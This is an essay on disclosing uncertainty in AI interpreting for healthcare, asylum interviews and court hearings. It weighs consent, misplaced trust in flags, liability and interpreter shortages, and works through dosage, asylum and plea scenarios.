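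The consent argument mainly supports use notices and general warnings. It also supports an utterance flag when the doubtful sentence bears on a patient's choice, such as whether to have surgery. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* counts doubt about whether anyone has validated a model in the patient's population among the more defensible reasons for refusing AI. A useful notice for a Somali speaker would therefore include how well the system performs in Somali. In her questions for NCIHC (2024), Roat also asks how hospitals will let patients accept or decline AI interpreting every time, with a qualified human as the alternative. That offer has to come from a human speaker or a recording of one, since a patient can't meaningfully accept a machine through the machine's own translation.

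Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) set a limit to this argument in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. They argue that if a doctor has credible reason to think an AI tool is faulty, the patient's permission does not make it acceptable to use, because patients cannot assess or repair the fault. A patient's signature on a consent form therefore does not make it acceptable for a hospital to use an AI interpreter whose Somali output it knows is mostly wrong.

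### Is imperfect help better than none?

Some critics reject AI interpreting in high-stakes settings altogether, even if the system flags its uncertainty. The American Translators Association asks readers to imagine that the only witness to a child's abuse speaks Zapotec, a language of Mexico, and that an algorithm translates the testimony. The association also reports that the World Health Organization tested Wordly, an AI interpreting system, for its own meetings. Only one of 90 tests passed, and even that one contained errors that could have damaged the organization's reputation. The tests used the organization's official languages, all of which have plenty of data. They predate the newest models, and speeches at such meetings differ from what patients say, so the results don't transfer directly to a clinic in 2026.

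Lopez Vera worries that once AI becomes routine, everyone could come to accept a lower standard of care for patients who don't speak English, and that speakers of the least-resourced languages would suffer most.

Others start with the people who have no interpreter. *Beyond translation* cites evidence that patients understand more with any language assistance than with ad hoc efforts. Austin (2026) reports in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* that fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters serve all of Chicago's Cook County, and that defendants have to wait for them. A comparison between AI and a qualified interpreter may seem irrelevant to a defendant who is still waiting.

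The two camps are partly answering different questions. Lopez Vera sets aside whether AI is better than no interpreting, and accepts it as a supplement when no professional is available. *Beyond translation* takes a similar middle position. It would allow AI for low-risk content, require human interpreters for consent and complex diagnoses, and have clinicians stop and defer to an interpreter whenever the patient's understanding is uncertain.

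Imperfect interpreting can be worse than none. A doctor with no interpreter knows that she hasn't understood the patient and may order a scan or keep him in overnight, but if she is given a fluent, wrong translation, she thinks she has his history and acts on it. Imperfect interpreting is better than none only if errors are rare or people can tell when one is likely. Those who defend AI interpreting as a stopgap therefore have at least as much reason to want disclosure as its critics do.

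### Misplaced trust and ignored flags

If a system flags some sentences as uncertain, people may trust the others too much. Suppose 80 of 1,000 sentences contain a serious error. Without flags, a doctor stays alert and stops a quarter of the errors, so 60 get through. With flags, she no longer questions the unflagged sentences, but she stops 60% of the flagged errors. If the system flags 60% of all the errors, 51 get through, a modest improvement. If it flags only a quarter of them, 68 get through, which is worse than having no flags. In this example, the system has to flag about 42% of the errors to break even.

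This is a good reason not to display flags from weak detectors. Suppliers should have to publish the share of serious errors that their flags catch in each language, and the display should never suggest that an unflagged sentence has passed a check.

Users may also learn to ignore flags that appear too often. According to the Greenwall Foundation, a bioethics funder, Mello and colleagues similarly caution that notifying patients about every AI tool could overwhelm them and erode their trust. The decision rule partly addresses this objection, because its threshold rises as people stop responding. For doses, a routine confirmation may hold people's attention better than an alarm, since staff would expect it every time.

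### Who takes the blame

A warning may do more to protect the institution than the patient. If a tablet warns a patient that it can make mistakes, the hospital can later argue that she knew the risk. The American Translators Association expects AI companies to disclaim all liability, and the Lowy Institute article warns that governments can blame technology for errors that result from their own policies.

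Durdiyeva describes a similar case with a human interpreter. An asylum seeker whose age was in dispute had signed a form saying that he understood the interpreter. He later said that the interpreter did not understand Sudanese Arabic, and that he had not complained earlier because he didn't know he could. The judge dismissed his complaint as lacking substance.

The remedy is to keep responsibility with those who can act on the warning. The Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET, 2024) has presented principles for AI interpreting that include company accountability for errors and harms. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, likewise describes consent as "a process rather than a liability waiver". A flag on a specific utterance can even make it harder to shift the blame. If the system showed the doctor a flag and stored it with the audio, she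 could not claim she had no reason to doubt the translation. The objection is much stronger against a general warning that only the patient receives.

In an asylum interview, an official might also use a flag against the applicant, by discounting the flagged answer or mistaking the system's uncertainty for the applicant's. This fear is reasonable. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* tells of a woman who described abuse by "mi jefe", a colloquial Spanish phrase for one's father. AI translated it as "my boss", and the authorities at first denied her asylum.

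But that error seems to have counted against her even though nobody had flagged it. Without a flag, an official who finds a discrepancy is likely to suspect the applicant first. In another of Durdiyeva's cases, a judge disbelieved a man who said he had been shot in the shoulder, because his doctor's notes did not record the shooting. The man blamed language barriers, but the judge rejected that explanation. An appeal judge later overturned the decision because of how the first judge had assessed credibility and expert evidence. A flag in the medical notes would have given the man's explanation some support from the start.

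Shehadeh (2026), a British school student who spoke to immigration practitioners and an interpreter, argues that the official record should treat the interpreter as a variable instead of a neutral channel. Durdiyeva's cases are better evidence for the same point. In *AA v SOSHD*, the opposing side did not argue that the witness's letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT had translated it. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only one case, and a person had checked the translation.

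Applicants should not have to rely on an official's goodwill. Durdiyeva recommends assuring them that complaints about interpreting will not count against them, and the same assurance should cover uncertainty flags. Officials should not draw an adverse conclusion from a flagged answer until they have asked the question again through a reliable interpreter. They also should not ignore a flagged answer that helps the applicant.

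### Cheap substitutes and missing interpreters

Disclosure could also make it easier to replace human interpreters. Murphy (2026) reports in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that the Irish Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, is considering AI translators to save money. A frank warning might help such a plan win approval, because nobody could accuse the court of hiding the risk.

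Spector-Bagdady and London's argument supplies the best reply. Disclosure does not excuse an institution from first showing that the system is good enough. Published error rates for each language would also make it harder to present the machine as an interpreter's equal. This reply is incomplete, however, because someone has to enforce the standard, and disclosure alone would not stop a court that had already decided to cut its budget.

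Strict deferral, in which the system passes every doubtful sentence to a human, works well where humans are available, but elsewhere it amounts to refusing service. If the system's confidence signals were as weak as those in Grimbly's test, it would defer on nearly everything a Hausa speaker said. In Cook County, she would then have to wait in the queue that Austin describes.

Deferral therefore needs a fallback, such as a telephone interpreter, a relay through a second language or a later appointment. If delay is more dangerous than a likely error, the doctor may have to continue with the machine, ask each important question in more than one way and prefer treatments that are safe whichever answer is right. A hospital can't really defer without a protocol for switching to a human in the middle of a session, and NCIHC also asks hospitals for theirs.

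Interpreters are scarce partly because of how institutions treat them. Durdiyeva saw one offer that would have paid a British court interpreter £64.71 for three hours. Better pay might help speakers of rare languages more than any adjustment to an AI interpreter's confidence threshold.

### A dosage instruction

A doctor tells a Hausa-speaking father to give his daughter 5 millilitres of an antibiotic twice a day. Because a wrong dose could be serious, the clinic confirms every dose, whether or not the AI interpreter flags its translation as uncertain. The doctor should see any flag first, since she knows the correct instruction and can reword it. If two meanings are plausible, her screen should show both in English, such as "twice a day" and "for two days".

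The father should hear a recording of a Hausa speaker explaining that a machine is interpreting and that he will need to confirm the dose. *Beyond translation* recommends "teach-back" for medication schedules, in which patients explain the instruction in their own words. Because the same machine would interpret his explanation, it is safer for him to show the doctor by drawing the medicine up to the right mark on a syringe and pointing to the two times on a clock. If he still gets either wrong on a second attempt, the doctor should call a human interpreter before the father leaves.

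The pharmacist should also know that a machine interpreted the instructions, because she may be the last professional to see the family before the first dose.

### An asylum interview

A Tigrinya-speaking applicant tells an official how long soldiers detained her, and the system rates "two nights" and "two months" as almost equally likely translations. The system should disclose this to both of them immediately, because only she knows the answer and the official needs to know that the uncertainty came from the translation, not from her. A recorded message in Tigrinya can explain that the translation is uncertain and ask her to show the length of time on a calendar. The record should include the audio, both candidate translations and her clarification, so that her lawyer and any appeal judge can check them.

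If the system keeps flagging her answers, perhaps because of her dialect, the official should stop and rebook the interview with a human interpreter. Durdiyeva notes that the average wait at British immigration and asylum tribunals is 63 weeks. An error that has to be corrected on appeal could therefore delay the case by more than a year.

A flag can also disappear after the interview. The Home Office said in 2025 that it did not use AI for interpreting, but it does use AI to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the tool reached all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, that it can omit or reframe facts, and that the Home Office does not tell claimants about it. Of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked, 45 failed, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum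 Interviews* (2026). Claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary.

If a summary stated "detained for two months" and left out the flag, the official deciding the claim would treat the length of detention as certain. An authority that uses both kinds of tool should include every unresolved flag in the summary, and its officials should read the flagged passages in the full transcript.

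### A plea hearing

A judge asks a Mam-speaking defendant whether he understands that pleading guilty means giving up his right to a trial. The AI interpreter translates the question, then translates his answer as "yes" with high confidence. That confidence may be justified, but it isn't evidence that he understood the question.

A guilty plea is valid only if the defendant understands what he is giving up. It also removes the trial at which a misunderstanding might have come to light. An error therefore does great harm, and flagging uncertainty would probably not prevent much of it. Mam may have no ready equivalent for a legal term such as "waive", and neither the judge nor the defendant could tell whether the system had chosen a misleading translation. An AI interpreter should not handle the plea at all, however few flags it raises.

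Waiting for a human interpreter can also harm the defendant. If he is in jail and no Mam interpreter is free for three weeks, he stays there for those three weeks because of the language he speaks. The judge can look for an interpreter by video or a relay through Spanish, and can consider releasing him in the meantime. The court could still use a machine to tell him that his hearing has moved and when it will be, if someone also gives him the new date in writing.

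The judge, both lawyers and the defendant should know about even this limited use, and the court should put it on the record. The judge needs to hear of any doubt immediately because she can stop the hearing. Canon 8 would require a human interpreter to report doubt immediately too. She should also ask the defence lawyer how he explained the plea offer to his client. If he used a translation app in a jail visiting room, nobody in court would have heard any errors, so he should go through the offer again with a human interpreter before the judge accepts a plea.
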